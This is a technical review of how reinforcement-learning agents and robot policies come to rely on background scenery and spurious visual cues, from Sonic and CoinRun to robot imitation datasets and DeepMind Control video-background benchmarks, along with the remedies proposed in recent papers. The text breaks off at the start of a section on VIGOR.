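In a side-scrolling game, the scenery slides backwards as the player moves forward, so its position shows how far the player has come. Song and colleagues made a saliency map of an agent trained on *Sonic the Hedgehog*, and it highlighted clouds, background textures and the timer at the top left of the screen. They then trained some agents with only the scoreboard visible and others with it covered. Those that saw only the scoreboard still reached the same reward in training.

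### The Sonic scoreboard

The experiment used the benchmark from *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018), which has 47 training levels and 11 test levels from three Sonic games. The test levels mostly reuse textures and objects from the training levels but arrange them differently. Reward depends on how far Sonic gets to the right. Reaching the end of a level earns 9,000 points, whatever its length, plus up to 1,000 for speed. Song's agents trained until they averaged 5,000 points, a little over half of a level, and earned about 1,100 on the test levels.

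The timer is useful to an agent because the training levels never change. Sonic always starts in the same place, so an agent that repeats its successful moves meets each obstacle at about the same time and can respond to the timer instead of, say, a pit. The benchmark randomly delays some actions by one frame, which makes the timer less reliable but still useful. Nichol and colleagues also tested a scripted player called JERK, which ignores the screen and replays the button sequences that have earned the most points so far. Over a million steps of practice on each test level, it averaged 1,904 points, compared with 1,489 for a PPO agent that learned from the screen with the same amount of practice.

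It is less clear how an agent that saw only the scoreboard coped with 47 levels, because the timer starts at zero in all of them. The ring count, which is also on the scoreboard, could help the agent tell levels apart after a few seconds. Alternatively, the same routine of running right and jumping may earn much of the reward in many levels.

Song and colleagues trained new agents with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. The average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for a small convolutional network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for the deeper IMPALA network. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the improvements are about two and three standard deviations.

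But the scoreboard explains only a small part of the failure. Covering it recovered 120 of the roughly 3,900 points that separated IMPALA's training and test rewards. Clouds and textures may explain more, but the researchers did not cover those. The test levels also have new layouts, which would be difficult even for an agent that ignored the scenery.

A score display works as a shortcut only if it changes at the right moment. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained networks to predict the reward in Atari games from the screen. In the submarine game Seaquest, the displayed score changes as soon as the player earns a point, and the saliency map highlighted the score. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the map highlighted the ball instead. Removing the score left the Breakout predictions unchanged but made the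 Seaquest predictions much noisier. With the score hidden, an agent that learned from these noisy predictions still earned 540 points in Seaquest, compared with 934 for one that learned from the true reward.

### Two signals from the same state

Song and colleagues describe the Sonic problem with the formula

observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here s is the state of the game and θ identifies the level. The function f produces the features that all levels share, g_θ produces those specific to one level, and h combines them into an image. Both f and g_θ depend on s, so unlike the driving videos behind the Atari games, the background can contain everything the agent needs in its training levels. Song and colleagues call the resulting fault observational overfitting. An agent with this fault does worse in a new level even if only the appearance of the game has changed.

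A one-dimensional case shows how this happens. Suppose the state is a single number s and the correct action is also s. In the training level, both parts of the observation equal s. A policy that puts weight α on the shared part and 1 − α on the background responds with

αs + (1 − α)s = s

This is correct for every α, so the training reward cannot distinguish a policy that relies on the shared part from one that relies on the background. Now suppose the background part is −s in a new level. The response becomes

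αs − (1 − α)s = (2α − 1)s

With α = 1 the action is still correct. With α = 0.75 it is half as strong as it should be, with α = 0.5 it is zero, and with α = 0 it is the exact opposite of the correct action.

Gradient descent reaches α = 0.5 if both weights start at zero. As in the three-term controller, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so they rise together until they add up to 1. Starting weights of 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.6 and 0.4, and the response in the new level is 0.6s − 0.4s = 0.2s. The untrained policy gives the same response (0.3s − 0.1s), so training on the first level did not improve the policy's behaviour in the new one.

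Starting from zero weights avoided the damage when the controller's background was constant, but it doesn't here, because the background predicts the right action and training increases its weight. Adding a second training level solves the problem if its background behaves differently. Suppose the relevant feature has weight a and the background has weight b. The original level requires a + b = 1, and a level where the background's relationship to the right action is reversed requires a − b = 1, so the only solution is a = 1 and b = 0.

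### More levels, more background and larger networks

The one-step proof by Song and colleagues also shows how much weight gradient descent leaves on the background. In their problem, the best action cancels the state, and each level has its own random background function. If the weights start at zero and there are m training levels, the shared part ends up with m/(m + 1) of its ideal weight. One level gives 0.5, as in the example above, and ten levels give 0.91. On a new level, the loss from the resulting error is about a quarter of the loss from taking no action if the policy trained on one level, and less than 1% if it trained on ten.

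Large random starting weights are a more persistent problem. For a state of 10 numbers, a background of 1,000 numbers, and starting weights with a standard deviation of 1, the formula in the proof gives an extra cost of about 75 after training on one level and 50 after training on ten, whereas taking no action costs only 5. Ten levels are not enough because they constrain just 100 of the 1,010 input directions. With 100 levels, the extra cost falls to about 1. Making the starting weights a tenth as large divides all these extra costs by 100.

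The researchers also tested linear policies that act repeatedly, so that each action affects later states. The gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of background dimensions, so quadrupling the dimensions would roughly double the gap. The gap does not grow this way in the one-step formula. Song and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds worse solutions in the multi-step problem because its cost function has a more complicated shape.

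Larger policies often generalised better. Extra linear layers reduced the generalisation gap, even though a stack of linear layers can represent only what a single one can. To measure memorisation, Song and colleagues gave convolutional networks only the background part of the observation in a set of control tasks, so a network could succeed only by learning each level's background separately. The smallest network memorised 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA memorised 2 but not 5, and an enlarged IMPALA could not memorise even 2. The enlarged IMPALA also generalised best of the three when it received the full observation. Song and colleagues attribute this to implicit regularisation, in which a network's structure can steer training towards simpler solutions without an explicit penalty on the weights.

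They also tested larger networks on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, which was inspired by the Sonic benchmark. According to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), progress on Sonic was hard to measure because agents struggled to generalise from its few training levels, whereas CoinRun can generate a practically unlimited number.

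Song and colleagues trained 16 network designs on 100 CoinRun levels. All scored 9 or 10 points in training, but their test scores ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. Size alone did not determine test scores. ResNet, an image-recognition network, scored 5.5 with 50 layers, 5.0 with 101 and 5.5 with 152. A design that applied attention directly to the pixels scored lowest.

In a separate test of simple fully connected networks, larger networks did better. They trained on unlimited levels, so the improvement may partly reflect better learning in general. CoinRun's layouts also change between levels, and none of these scores isolates the effect of the background.

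### A robot that pulls books from a shelf

In the one-dimensional example, the background was a perfect guide to the right action during training. A less reliable background can also mislead a policy. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a robot arm that learned by imitation to pull a book from a shelf. If the book is alone, the robot should pull it out horizontally. If another book lies on top, it has to use a vertical motion so that the upper book doesn't fall. *CUPID* (2025), an earlier paper on the same experiment, gives the number of demonstrations of each kind:

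| Situation | Correct motion | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book alone | Horizontal | 60 | 0 |
| Another book on top | Vertical | 20 | 40 |

A rule that uses only the background (horizontal for white, vertical for dark) picks the right motion in 100 of the 120 demonstrations, while a rule that checks whether there is a book on top is right in all 120. Even so, the trained policy often pulled horizontally when there was a book on top, and the upper book fell. The policy succeeded in 44% of 25 trials. All of them had a white background, so the experiment did not measure whether a dark one would have prevented these mistakes.

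Agia then used a method called CUPID (Curating Performance-Influencing Demonstrations) to choose better training data. It estimates how each demonstration affects the robot's success, without retraining the policy once for every demonstration. The robot first makes a number of test runs, 25 in this case, and each run counts as +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The method then compares every step of a demonstration with every step of a test run, using an influence function:

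influence = −∇log π(a′|s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

The demonstration step is an observation s paired with an action a, and ℓ(s, a) is the policy's error in imitating it. The gradient of this error and the curvature H of the total training error indicate how the policy's weights would shift if this step counted slightly more in training. The remaining term measures how that shift would change the probability of action a′, which the robot took in situation s′ during the test run. A positive influence means the demonstration made the action more likely.

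CUPID scores a demonstration by adding up its influences on each test run, multiplying the total by +1 if the run succeeded or −1 if it failed, and averaging over the runs. For example, a demonstration with a total influence of 0.4 on a failed run and 0.1 on a successful one scores (−0.4 + 0.1)/2 = −0.15, because it did more to encourage the failure than the success. A demonstration with a total influence of 0.1 on the failed run and 0.3 on the successful one scores +0.1. The method removes the demonstrations with the lowest scores, or adds those with the highest scores from a separate collection.

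In the bookshelf task, it filtered out many horizontal pulls in front of a white background, which left a more balanced dataset. A policy trained on the re-selected demonstrations succeeded in 21 of 25 trials (84%), up from 11 of 25. Chance in the trials is unlikely to explain the difference.

Other selection methods did worse. One trained a classifier to distinguish camera images of successful and failed runs. The classifier apparently associated failure with the upper book, which was present in the failed runs, instead of with the white background. Removing demonstrations with an upper book would make the correlation even stronger. Another method favoured consistent movements, so it mostly selected the horizontal pulls, which vary less, and produced almost no improvement.

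CUPID's scores are approximations, because an influence function estimates the effect of slightly changing a demonstration's weight, not of removing the demonstration completely. The scores also do not show that the background is the cause of the problem. The method could rebalance this dataset only because 20 demonstrations already paired the vertical motion with a white background. Without such counterexamples, re-selection can't remove the correlation between background and motion, and someone has to collect or generate new data.

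### How large robot datasets create shortcuts

Counterexamples are scarce in the datasets behind large pretrained robot policies. Xing and colleagues examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes from many separate projects. Scenes and camera positions vary little within each project's sub-dataset. The sub-datasets also overlap little, which the researchers call fragmentation. The look of a scene therefore indicates its sub-dataset and so the likely task. In a simulation, three policies trained on the collection were instructed to put a spoon on a towel, but all consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different sub-dataset.

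The researchers derived a formula for the strength of this link in a simple case, with two sub-datasets of equal size that share no tasks and no viewpoints. Within each, task and viewpoint are independent. The normalised mutual information between task and viewpoint, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other, is

I = 4 / (C + 4)

where C measures diversity. It is the sum of four entropies, one for the tasks and one for the viewpoints in each sub-dataset. One option has an entropy of 0 bits, two equally common options have 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. If each sub-dataset has a single task and a single viewpoint, C = 0 and I = 1. With two of each, C = 4 and I falls to 0.5, and with four of each it is 0.33.

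More diversity weakens the link but doesn't remove it, because in all three cases the viewpoint still reveals the sub-dataset and rules out half of the tasks. To remove the link, the sub-datasets have to overlap. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound on I that falls to zero once both sub-datasets contain the same tasks and viewpoints.

This bound can't hold in general, because how often each task and viewpoint appears also matters. Suppose one sub-dataset uses task 1 in 90% of its recordings and viewpoint A in 90%, while the other uses each in 10%. Both contain the same tasks and viewpoints, but 41% of all recordings combine task 1 with viewpoint A, compared with the 25% expected if task and viewpoint were unrelated.

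In LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, all three policies tested relied less on shortcuts when each sub-dataset covered a wider range of viewpoints or when the two ranges were closer together. As the data improved, the policies stopped carrying out the wrong task before they began to succeed at the right one. More varied object positions helped the two policies that receive written instructions but not the one that works from images alone.

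Policies follow the scenery even though written instructions name the task directly. The researchers point out that images differ more between sub-datasets than instructions do, and they hypothesise that networks learn the larger differences first. This might also explain why the bookshelf robot followed a large white area rather than a single book, although no one has tested this.

If new recordings are too expensive, artificial images can supply some of the missing combinations. Xing and colleagues generated an artificial version of every training image from the other viewpoint, which raised their real robot arm's success rate with mismatched viewpoints from 20% to 55%. Real recordings of a third object had worked better. In another experiment, the researchers swapped objects between images. The policy's tendency to carry out the wrong task, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.8 to 0.25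 on the real robot but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation.

### Two changes to the training method

Two methods from 2026 change what the policy learns from its images. Gerigk and colleagues developed task scrubbing, which makes the image less reliable for identifying the task. During training, an added classifier learns to predict the task from the policy's image features, while the part of the network that produces those features is trained to make the classifier fail. This keeps the features shifting, so the written instruction becomes the easier cue to use.

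They trained policies on two tasks at a time, each paired with its own visual cue, and then tested them with the cues swapped. In one simulated test, the background was brown when the instruction was to place a cube on the left and white when the instruction was to place it on the right. Some of the policies were based on π0 and its successor π0.5, large pretrained models from the company Physical Intelligence. SmolVLA-V1 is a variant of the smaller SmolVLA. The table gives percentages without and with task scrubbing.

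| Policy and cue | Success, cues swapped | Wrong task, cues swapped | Success, training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, viewpoint | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0, background colour | 0 → 62 | 100 → 0 | 94 → 85 |
| π0.5, viewpoint | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |
| π0.5, background colour | 0 → 39 | 100 → 39 | 97 → 57 |
| SmolVLA-V1 on a real robot, cup colour and towel | 0 → 100 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 97.5 |

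Task scrubbing worked well for π0 and SmolVLA-V1 but less reliably for π0.5. In the viewpoint test, one of three π0.5 training runs kept a shortcut rate of about 90%. The method also requires task labels and a suitable strength for the classifier's signal. The researchers chose this strength partly by how it affected success with swapped cues, so the method may help somewhat less than reported when nobody has identified the shortcut in advance.

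Scrubbing made the policies rely less on the misleading cue but did not erase it. After training, new classifiers could still identify the task from the image features. Penalising attention to the image worked less well. It raised the measured influence of language above 90% in every policy, but π0 still carried out the wrong task in 68% of trials with swapped viewpoints, so the image could still determine the action even when it received little attention.

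For the second method, DILL (Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead), Kim and colleagues first train an encoder on altered versions of robot videos. The encoder learns to give similar codes to the same clip with different backgrounds, viewpoints or lighting, and different codes to different clips. The policy then learns to predict the code of the next few frames and uses this prediction to choose its action. Since the code is meant to leave out the scenery, predicting it should encourage the policy to represent how the task will develop.

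In a LIBERO test with swapped viewpoints, DILL raised success from 0 to 58% and reduced the shortcut score from 0.73 to 0.05. A version that predicted ordinary video features, which include the scenery, never succeeded and had a shortcut score of 0.65, so predicting the future was not enough by itself. On a real robot, DILL raised success with swapped cues from 29.7% to 80.2%. A version that used the scenery-free code of the present instead of the future did just as well there (83.3%), so the code, not the prediction, seems to counter this shortcut. Prediction still added about 5 percentage points when the researchers changed the robot's visual surroundings in other ways.

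Kim and colleagues also tested DILL on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the appearance of the LIBERO tasks without pairing any cue with a task. They compared DILL with OpenVLA-OFT, another large robot policy, and with their own base policy trained on the same altered videos without DILL. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Lighting | Background | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
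| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 |
| Base policy, altered videos | 82.0 | 39.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 6.3 |
| DILL | 81.6 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 68.7 |

DILL has the highest average over the four kinds of change, 69.1% compared with 57.7% for OpenVLA-OFT. Its lead comes from camera changes and sensor noise. With new backgrounds, OpenVLA-OFT does much better than DILL and loses less than 2 points from its original score. DILL still beats the base policy by 19.5 points with new backgrounds. Both were trained on the same altered videos and score almost the same in unchanged scenes, so data augmentation alone does not explain DILL's robustness.

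A policy can also become insensitive to its surroundings and still lack information it needs. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies to put an object in a container, then added similar-looking objects and containers to the scene. Success in the harder of two simulated tasks fell from 99.7% to 14%. Pasting distractors into the training images raised it to 64%. The resulting policy's internal state hardly changed when distractors appeared, but it represented the container's position poorly. Another policy also received cropped pictures of the correct object and container. Its internal state changed slightly more but represented the position more clearly. After a successful pick-up, this policy always placed the object correctly, while the policy trained with pasted distractors alone did so 66% of the time.

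## Simulated bodies in front of video: how large the loss is and which training methods reduce it

The DeepMind Control Suite is a collection of simulated bodies that an agent moves by setting the forces on them. A two-legged cheetah has to run, a walker has to stand or walk, and a cart has to swing a pole upright. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the highest score is 1,000. Researchers can replace the background without changing the physics or the reward. Many groups have also tested their methods on the same few tasks, so the evidence is more systematic here than for racing, Atari or Sonic.

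In the standard version, the lighting and the background never change. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) points out that every change in the image therefore reflects a change in something relevant to the task. An agent can succeed by reacting to any change, and training never requires it to distinguish the body from other things that move.

### Video only in the test, or in training too

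Studies of these tasks use two easily confused protocols. In the first, the agent trains against a plain background and sees video only during testing, so a low score means that the policy depended on the old background. In the second, video also plays during training, so a low score may mean only that the agent had trouble learning with the distraction present, as in the Atari games with driving videos.

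The DeepMind Control Generalization Benchmark follows the first protocol and has two levels, which Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues describe in *MaDi* (2024). "Video easy" uses 10 videos and leaves the training floor visible, while "video hard" uses 100 and hides the floor.

The table shows DrQ's scores on both levels. DrQ is a reinforcement learning method that randomly shifts its training images by a few pixels, which helps it learn but does not change the scenery. The video scores come from *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The plain-background scores come from a separate implementation by Stone and colleagues, so the comparison is rough.

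| Task | Plain background | Video easy | Video hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 958 | 318 | 100 |
| Swing up a pole | 859 | 485 | 136 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 808 | 533 | 38 |
| Walk | 711 | 682 | 121 |

The walker's performance hardly drops until the floor disappears. Part of that loss may not strictly be background dependence, because the floor shows where the feet touch the ground. Stone and colleagues kept the floor visible for the cheetah and the walker in their suite because they considered it relevant to the task. But an agent can learn to walk well without seeing the floor, since the best method in Wang, Lin and colleagues' comparison still scored 739 for walking on video hard.

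Stone and colleagues also used the first protocol in one experiment, gradually fading in a video behind agents that had trained without any. The best agents lost half their score before the video made up 10% of the blend. They were far less sensitive to object colours, which had to vary by up to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 to halve the score. Camera changes had the same effect when they reached displacements of up to 18 degrees, along with some tilt and a change of distance. Still frames from the videos lowered scores about as much as moving ones, so the background's unfamiliar look was enough to cause the failure.

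### Training amid video, moving cameras and changing colours

The Distracting Control Suite is better known for the second protocol. Its benchmark combines video backgrounds, random object colours and a displaced camera during both training and testing. These distractions change only between runs in the static version, while in the dynamic version the video plays, the camera drifts and the colours shift during a run.

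Stone and colleagues first trained agents with one distraction at a time. As the researchers added training videos, scores on those videos fell, while scores on unfamiliar videos rose and then levelled off. Agents did better when the training videos played than when each run showed a single still frame, perhaps because the playing videos gave them more variety.

They then combined the distractions. The table shows what fraction of its undistracted score one agent kept in the dynamic version. The agent used QT-Opt, a method originally developed for robot grasping, with randomly cropped images. The easy level has 4 videos, and the medium level has 8 videos and larger camera and colour changes.

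| Level | Camera only | Colours only | Video only | Product of the three | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

The agent kept much less than the product, whereas the last two columns would match if each distraction removed its share of the score independently. All four methods kept less than their products at both levels and in both versions, although some gaps in the static version were small (0.22 against 0.24 in one case). The extra loss may occur because a network can get used to four videos as long as it always sees them from the same angle. A drifting camera shows different parts of each video, so the agent effectively faces many more backgrounds. Stone and colleagues did not test this explanation.

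They tested how much an agent can score without seeing the body by turning the camera backwards. At the medium level with moving distractions, the ordinary agents barely beat these blind ones. Their best average was 103 points, so a score around 100 in this setting is no evidence that an agent has learned to use the image.

### Laying photographs over the training images

The most common remedy for the first protocol is random overlay, a form of data augmentation that blends each training image with a photograph. Ha, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Dream to Generalize*, write it as

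o′ = (1 − α)·o + α·photo

where o is the original image and α sets the strength of the photograph. With α = 0.5, a background pixel of brightness 0.2 becomes 0.5 under a bright part of the photograph (0.8) and 0.1 under a black part. The next photograph gives different values, so the background varies as the value g did in the three-term controller, and relying on it causes errors in training. Overlay also adds detail that differs from place to place, which NetRand's random filter could not do in CarRacing.

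Overlay fades the body as well as the background. At α = 0.5, it halves the contrast between the body and its surroundings and adds clutter from the photograph. This can make it hard for the critic, the network that estimates future reward, to learn stable values. SVEA, one of the standard methods, therefore trains the critic on a mixture of clean and altered images, and trains the actor, which chooses the actions, on clean images only. SODA uses altered images only in a side task, separate from the reinforcement learning, that trains the network to produce similar codes for the clean and altered versions of an image.

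The next table gives average scores over five tasks, calculated from the per-task results of Wang, Lin and colleagues. All the agents trained with the plain background. PIE-G uses an image network pretrained on photographs, and SGQN trains the agent to focus on the few pixels with the highest saliency. T2RD, which Wang, Lin and colleagues developed, splits each image's code into "content" and "style" and gives the policy only the content.

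| Method | Video easy | Video hard |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 578 | 129 |
| SODA | 807 | 428 |
| SVEA | 848 | 470 |
| PIE-G | 835 | 680 |
| SGQN | 897 | 748 |
| T2RD | 900 | 703 |

The methods below the first row score within 100 points of each other on the easy level, but their scores differ much more on the hard level. T2RD has the best score in 9 of the 15 comparisons in its paper, which also include changed colours, and Wang, Lin and colleagues describe it as the state of the art. But SGQN, from 2022, has a higher average on video hard, because T2RD does much worse at walking (444 against 739) and at catching the ball (616 against 782).

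Wang, Lin and colleagues list 312 points for SODA's walker on video hard, while Ha and colleagues list 381, so small differences between papers mean little here.

Overlay also trains the agent on images similar to those in the test. The overlaid photographs come from Places, a large collection of pictures of scenes, and the test videos show natural scenes too, although Grooten and colleagues note that the two sets share no images. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution*, object that such methods assume prior knowledge of how the test will differ from training. A good score on video hard therefore does not guarantee that an agent can cope with a different kind of background, such as a flashing geometric pattern.

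### Masks that remove the background

A network could remove the background before the policy receives the image. *Unsupervised Visual Attention and Invariance for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Lian and Yu, 2021) describes such a system, called VAI, built without any hand-labelled images. VAI finds the body by its motion. A network has to rebuild the second of two training video frames from the first, but it can copy new visual information only around a few points that it selects. Since the training background hardly moves, these points are most useful on the body. The area around them becomes a foreground mask.

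This procedure would fail in front of a moving video, so VAI uses it only during training. A second network learns to recover the mask after researchers add coloured boxes, noise or other changes to the background, and it cleans the images at test time. Over eight tasks with video backgrounds not seen in training, an ordinary agent averaged 497 points and VAI averaged 678. Adding Places photographs to the altered backgrounds raised VAI's average to 757.

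An experiment with a simulated robot arm shows which part of VAI matters most. The arm learned to open a drawer on a table with a grid pattern and was then tested with other table surfaces. The figures are success rates in percent, and each row adds one component to the row above.

| Training | Grid (familiar) | Wood | Metal | Fabric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 98 | 18 | 35 | 2 |
| + altered images for the policy | 100 | 18 | 41 | 24 |
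| + foreground mask | 100 | 18 | 13 | 38 |
| + altered backgrounds for the mask network | 100 | 94 | 98 | 99 |

The mask alone barely changed the results on wood and worsened them on metal. A network that has learned to separate the foreground from one background can depend on that background, so a mask only moves the problem to an earlier stage unless the mask network also trains on varied backgrounds.

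MaDi, the method from Grooten and colleagues, learns its mask from the reward. A small network of three convolutional layers gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the image by these numbers before using it. This network adds only 0.2% to the number of weights. It has no training target of its own and is trained to reduce the critic's errors. Hiding a leg that the critic needs would increase those errors, so training discourages it.

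Hiding the background helps the critic only if the background varies, so MaDi also trains on strongly altered images that show the same moment of play with different scenery each time the agent revisits it. If a background pixel varies between 0.1 and 0.9 across visits, a mask value of 0.1 shrinks that range to between 0.01 and 0.09, making the critic's input from that pixel almost constant. Grooten and colleagues report results better than or competitive with the strongest earlier methods, including on a real robot arm with videos playing behind it.

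### Codes that keep only what predicts reward

Masks work on pixels, whereas another family of methods tries to define which differences between images matter, usually through bisimulation. Two situations are bisimilar if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to situations that are again bisimilar. The video behind a walker affects neither its rewards nor its movements, so two moments that differ only in the video count as the same.

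A distance turns this into a matter of degree:

d(i, j) = maxₐ ( |r(i, a) − r(j, a)| + γ W(P(i, a), P(j, a)) )

The first term is the difference in immediate reward after action a. P(i, a) is the distribution of possible next situations, and W measures how far apart two such distributions are, using d as the distance between individual situations. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later differences count less. If each action has only one possible outcome, W is the distance d between the two next situations.

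For example, if two poses differ in reward by 0.1 now but lead to the same next pose whatever the agent does, their distance is 0.1. If the difference persists at every later step and γ = 0.99, the distance is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Two frames with the same pose and different videos have a distance of zero. The best achievable future reward can't differ between two situations by more than their distance, so an agent can treat situations at distance zero as identical without losing reward.

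In practice, an agent has to estimate the distance from images, and this lets the video back in. Wang, Yang and colleagues write the change from one observation to the next as a product:

p(o′, r | o, a) = p(s′, r | s, a) · q(x′ | x)

Here s is the state of the body and x is the background. The second factor describes how the video changes on its own. An estimate based on successive images contains both factors, so a method can treat a difference between two videos as if it were a difference between two situations.

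CRESP takes one image and a fixed list of upcoming actions, and learns to predict the resulting sequence of rewards. It doesn't compare successive images, and the background video doesn't affect the rewards it predicts. The training targets are cosines and sines of randomly weighted sums of the rewards, which describe the whole distribution of reward sequences rather than only the average.

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained agents in one, two or three environments with different videos and tested them on new videos. This follows the second protocol, but with very little variety in training. CRESP-T, the improved version of the method, averaged 454, 680 and 672 points, compared with 499, 566 and 635 for DrQ, a simpler method. DrQ was ahead with one training environment, and CRESP-T's 114-point lead with two is only about one and a half times the combined standard error. With changing object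 colours instead of videos, CRESP-T's advantage was larger and more certain (560 against 350 with two environments).

Both methods did better with a second training video. This fits the one-dimensional Sonic example, where two levels with different backgrounds exposed a feature that one level could not. DBC, an earlier method that learns codes from the bisimulation distance, averaged only 186 with two environments, so a sound definition of relevance is evidently not enough if the agent can't estimate it well.

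### Why redrawing the image favours the background

World models, like the one that AttentionAgent outperformed in CarRacing, let an agent practise or plan with predicted image codes instead of acting. They have an additional problem when video plays during training. In Dreamer, the best-known family, much of the training signal comes from reconstruction, in which a decoder network must redraw the image from the code.

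The error in the redrawn image usually counts every pixel equally. Suppose the body covers 5% of a 64-by-64 image, or 205 of 4,096 pixels, and leaving a pixel out of the code adds 0.04 to the total squared error on average. Leaving out the body then adds about 8, and leaving out the background adds about 156. A code with limited room therefore reduces the error far more by storing the video than by storing the body, even though only the body matters for the task.

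With a plain background, this problem hardly arises. The decoder can store the background in its weights because it draws the same one every time, which leaves the code to describe the body. Wang, Lian and Yu found that VAI's decoder had stored remnants of the background in its fixed offsets, so they had to subtract its output for an empty code to get a clean mask.

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, identify a second reason that Dreamer's code retains the background video. Dreamer assumes that the current code contains everything from the past that helps to draw the current image. Consecutive video frames look much alike, so past frames help to draw the current one, and the code has to retain information about the video from step to step.

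Three methods from 2026 address background dependence in world models: VIBES (Freed and colleagues), TaskSense (Islam and Huber) and VIGOR (Park, Myung and colleagues). Their tests differed, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Background in training | Changes in the test | Average score | Others in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | Video | New videos, with colour and camera changes | 701 | HRSSM 599, DreamerV3 277 |
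| TaskSense | A random video frame at every step | The same kind of background | 490 | DreamerV3 397 |
| VIGOR | Plain | Seven kinds of visual change, one at a time | 778 | SRM 752, DreamerV3 635, TD-MPC2 599 |

### VIBES: predicting the next code instead of the image

VIBES has no decoder. Its code has to predict the reward, and it also has to contain whatever is needed to predict the next code. To enforce the second requirement, Freed and colleagues train two predictors of the next code. One receives only the current code and the action, while the other also receives all the earlier images and actions. The training objective includes the term

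log [ p(next code | code, action) / p(next code | full history) ]

If the code omits the body's speed, for instance, the second predictor can infer it from earlier images and will predict the next code better. If the second predictor gives the actual next code a probability density of 5 and the first gives it 2, the term is log(2/5) = −0.92, and training changes the code to reduce the difference. When the current code contains all the useful information, both predictors do equally well and the term is zero.

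Freed and colleagues acknowledge that a code that kept the entire history, including the video, would also satisfy this objective. The code's limited size and precision push it to discard the video. Their mathematical results cover only what the code must keep, so the evidence about what it discards is experimental.

In the Distracting Control Suite, VIBES averaged 701 points, while a version with the same architecture but a reconstruction objective averaged 417. Removing only the full-history predictor from VIBES gave 606, so most of the improvement came from dropping reconstruction. But with reconstruction, the cheetah ran almost as well (469 against 489) and the walker did better (639 against 574), and Freed and colleagues do not establish why. They took the scores for six of the ten competing methods from earlier papers. They ran the others themselves, including HRSSM, DreamerV3 and DBC,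 and DBC averaged only 68.

VIBES had its largest lead in a task where a two-part arm reaches for a randomly placed target. It scored 930, and the best competing method scored 598. Freed and colleagues suspect that many methods focus on the parts of the image that the agent's actions move. The target does not move, but the reward depends on it, so a representation that predicts reward has to include it.

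In a separate test, where a robot arm lifted a cube in front of photographs of 88 indoor scenes, the researchers also examined what the codes contained. For each image, they found the five others with the most similar codes. With DreamerV3, 41% of these showed the same scene, compared with 8% for VIBES and about 1% expected by chance. DreamerV3 still performed just as well as VIBES (607 against 562, a difference that could be due to chance), but it had about three times as many weights. A code can therefore hold a lot of information about the background and still support good control if it also has room for the body.

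### TaskSense: attention that needs a reason to choose the legs

TaskSense keeps Dreamer's decoder but restricts what it redraws. An attention network divides the image into an 8-by-8 grid and gives each cell an attention value between 0 and 1. The agent dims the image accordingly before encoding it, and the decoder redraws only the dimmed version. The attention network computes these values from the previous code, which contains the agent's current estimate of the situation, and does not receive the current image. The encoder also receives the attention values, because otherwise it could not distinguish a dark pixel from a dimmed one.

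A penalty on the total amount of attention encourages the network to attend to few cells. By itself, the penalty doesn't favor any cell over another, and the easiest way to satisfy it is to dim the whole image, which also makes the image easier to redraw. Islam and Huber therefore add a task called inverse dynamics, in which the network uses the difference between the features of two successive images to infer which action the agent took between them. The network can infer the action from the moving legs but not from a randomly chosen background frame.

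With this extra task, attention settled on the cheetah's legs against both the plain and the changing background. Without it, attention became diffuse, and scores fell substantially in both tasks where Islam and Huber removed it. Neither limiting attention nor redrawing the image was enough to direct attention to the body. AttentionAgent also had no training signal that favoured the road over noise, apart from the game score.

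TaskSense scored higher than DreamerV3 in all six tasks with distracting backgrounds, although two of the differences are tiny (1.9 against 0.7 for a hopping robot, and 972 against 966 for standing). With plain backgrounds, it averaged 708 against DreamerV3's 777, although Islam and Huber write that it "matches" DreamerV3. The running walker task had a larger gap, 474 against 724, apparently because dimming the image removed something useful. In their test, unlike in the original suite, the background jumps to a new frame at every step while the camera and colours stay fixed.

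Inverse dynamics may also direct attention to the wrong features in other tasks. In the reaching task, the target stays still, so it cancels out when the network compares two successive images and provides no information about the action. Islam and Huber acknowledge that features that predict the action do not always determine long-term reward. None of their six tasks has a separate target of this kind.

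### VIGOR: small errors in a planner's predictions

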